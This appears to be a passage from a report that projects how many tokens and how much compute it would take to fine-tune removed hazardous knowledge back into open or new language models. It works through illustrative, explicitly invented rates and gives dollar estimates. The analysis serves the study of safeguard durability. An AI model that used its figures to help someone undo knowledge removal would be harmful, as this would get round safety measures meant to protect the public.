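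### A simple projection

If removal methods and learning methods both improve, the future relearning cost depends on which improves faster:

future cost = today's cost × (growth in removal strength ÷ growth in learning efficiency)

Each year, growth in removal strength multiplies the number of examples needed to relearn removed knowledge by a factor R, and growth in learning efficiency divides it by a factor E. After t years, the number needed is today's number times (R/E)ᵗ, which rises when R is greater than E and falls when R is smaller.

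In the formula, R is 1 for weights that are already public, because the developer can no longer strengthen them. For these weights, only fine-tuning and the use of small corpora contribute to E. For each year's new models, R can be higher, but gains in base models also add to E.

The example below starts at 300 million tokens of distinct text, and all its rates are invented. Better fine-tuning improves data efficiency by a factor of 1.2 a year and better use of small corpora by a factor of 1.25, for a combined factor of 1.5. New models also gain a factor of 1.2 a year from better base models, which brings their total to 1.8.

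| | Weights released today | Each year's newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in removal strength (invented) | × 1 | × 2 |
| Yearly growth in learning efficiency (invented) | × 1.5 | × 1.8 |
| Cost today | 300 million tokens | 300 million tokens |
| Cost after 3 years | 89 million | 412 million |
| Cost after 5 years | 40 million | 508 million |

The newest models become harder to retrain, while the old weights lose almost 90% of their resistance. Because both remain available, the newest models' added resistance protects only against uses that the older model is too weak for. That added resistance also depends on the growth rates. If removal strength grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2, the number of tokens needed to retrain the newest model would fall to 121 million after five years.

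Nobody has measured either rate. The yearly gains in pretraining can't be used to estimate E, because they are reductions in the compute needed for general capability, and some of them come from choosing better text. Kotha and Liang's factor of 1.87 does measure learning from a fixed amount of text, but it came from one improvement and may not recur every year.

Some evidence on R also comes as one-time jumps. At about 1 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method raised the number of PubMed tokens needed for parity more than 20-fold compared with document filtering alone. If that advantage carried over in full to a dangerous subject, learning efficiency growing by a factor of 1.5 a year would cancel it in a little over seven years, or a little over four if the factor were 2. The method's smaller advantage on medical questions suggests the real period would be shorter.

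The projection also assumes that the two factors are independent. A new fine-tuning method could undo one kind of removal completely and barely affect another, as happened when Rosati and colleagues rewrote an unlearned model's weights in an equivalent form and it relearned in about a tenth as many steps. The amount of data needed also can't fall indefinitely, because a model can only learn an unguessable fact from text that contains it.

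### Scarce text and cheap compute

Whether 300 million tokens is a lot depends on how much text exists on the subject and how easily someone can get it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person can find 50 million tokens on a scarce subject. Under the projection, the old weights would protect against that person for about four and a half years, until relearning took fewer than 50 million tokens.

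If the subject is common and the person can find 5 billion tokens of text about it, they could restore the removed knowledge in either model today. For the newest models, the number of tokens needed to relearn it is rising by 11% a year, and at that rate it would take about 27 years to reach 5 billion. A safety margin in tokens therefore protects only subjects on which text is scarce. Medicine is a poor guide to those subjects, because anyone can download biomedical papers in bulk.

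The subject that O'Brien's team removed lies somewhere between the two. They had 305 million tokens of relevant text to fine-tune on, so at least that much exists under a broad definition of the subject. Some of the most dangerous details may appear in only a few documents, or in none that are public. The supply of those details is small no matter how much general text exists, and synthetic expansion can't enlarge it.

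When text is plentiful, the remaining cost is compute, which is low for most models. Casper and colleagues observe that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on all 455 million of EntiGraph's synthetic tokens takes about 6 × 8 billion × 455 million, or 2.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. Assuming a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the training would take about 15 hours and cost about $45, not counting the cost of generating the text.

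Larger models cost more to train. If every parameter processed every token, the same training would cost about $17,000 for a model with 3 trillion parameters, and it would need many chips just to hold the weights. That would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the price.

Finding and checking good text could cost far more than the training does. The benchmark behind the *Deep Ignorance* experiments cost more than $200,000, thousands of times the $45 above. A person trying to retrain a model might not need material of that quality, and a capable model could do some of the searching and sorting. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data is, and they leave open whether larger and more sample-efficient models will need more extensive filtering.
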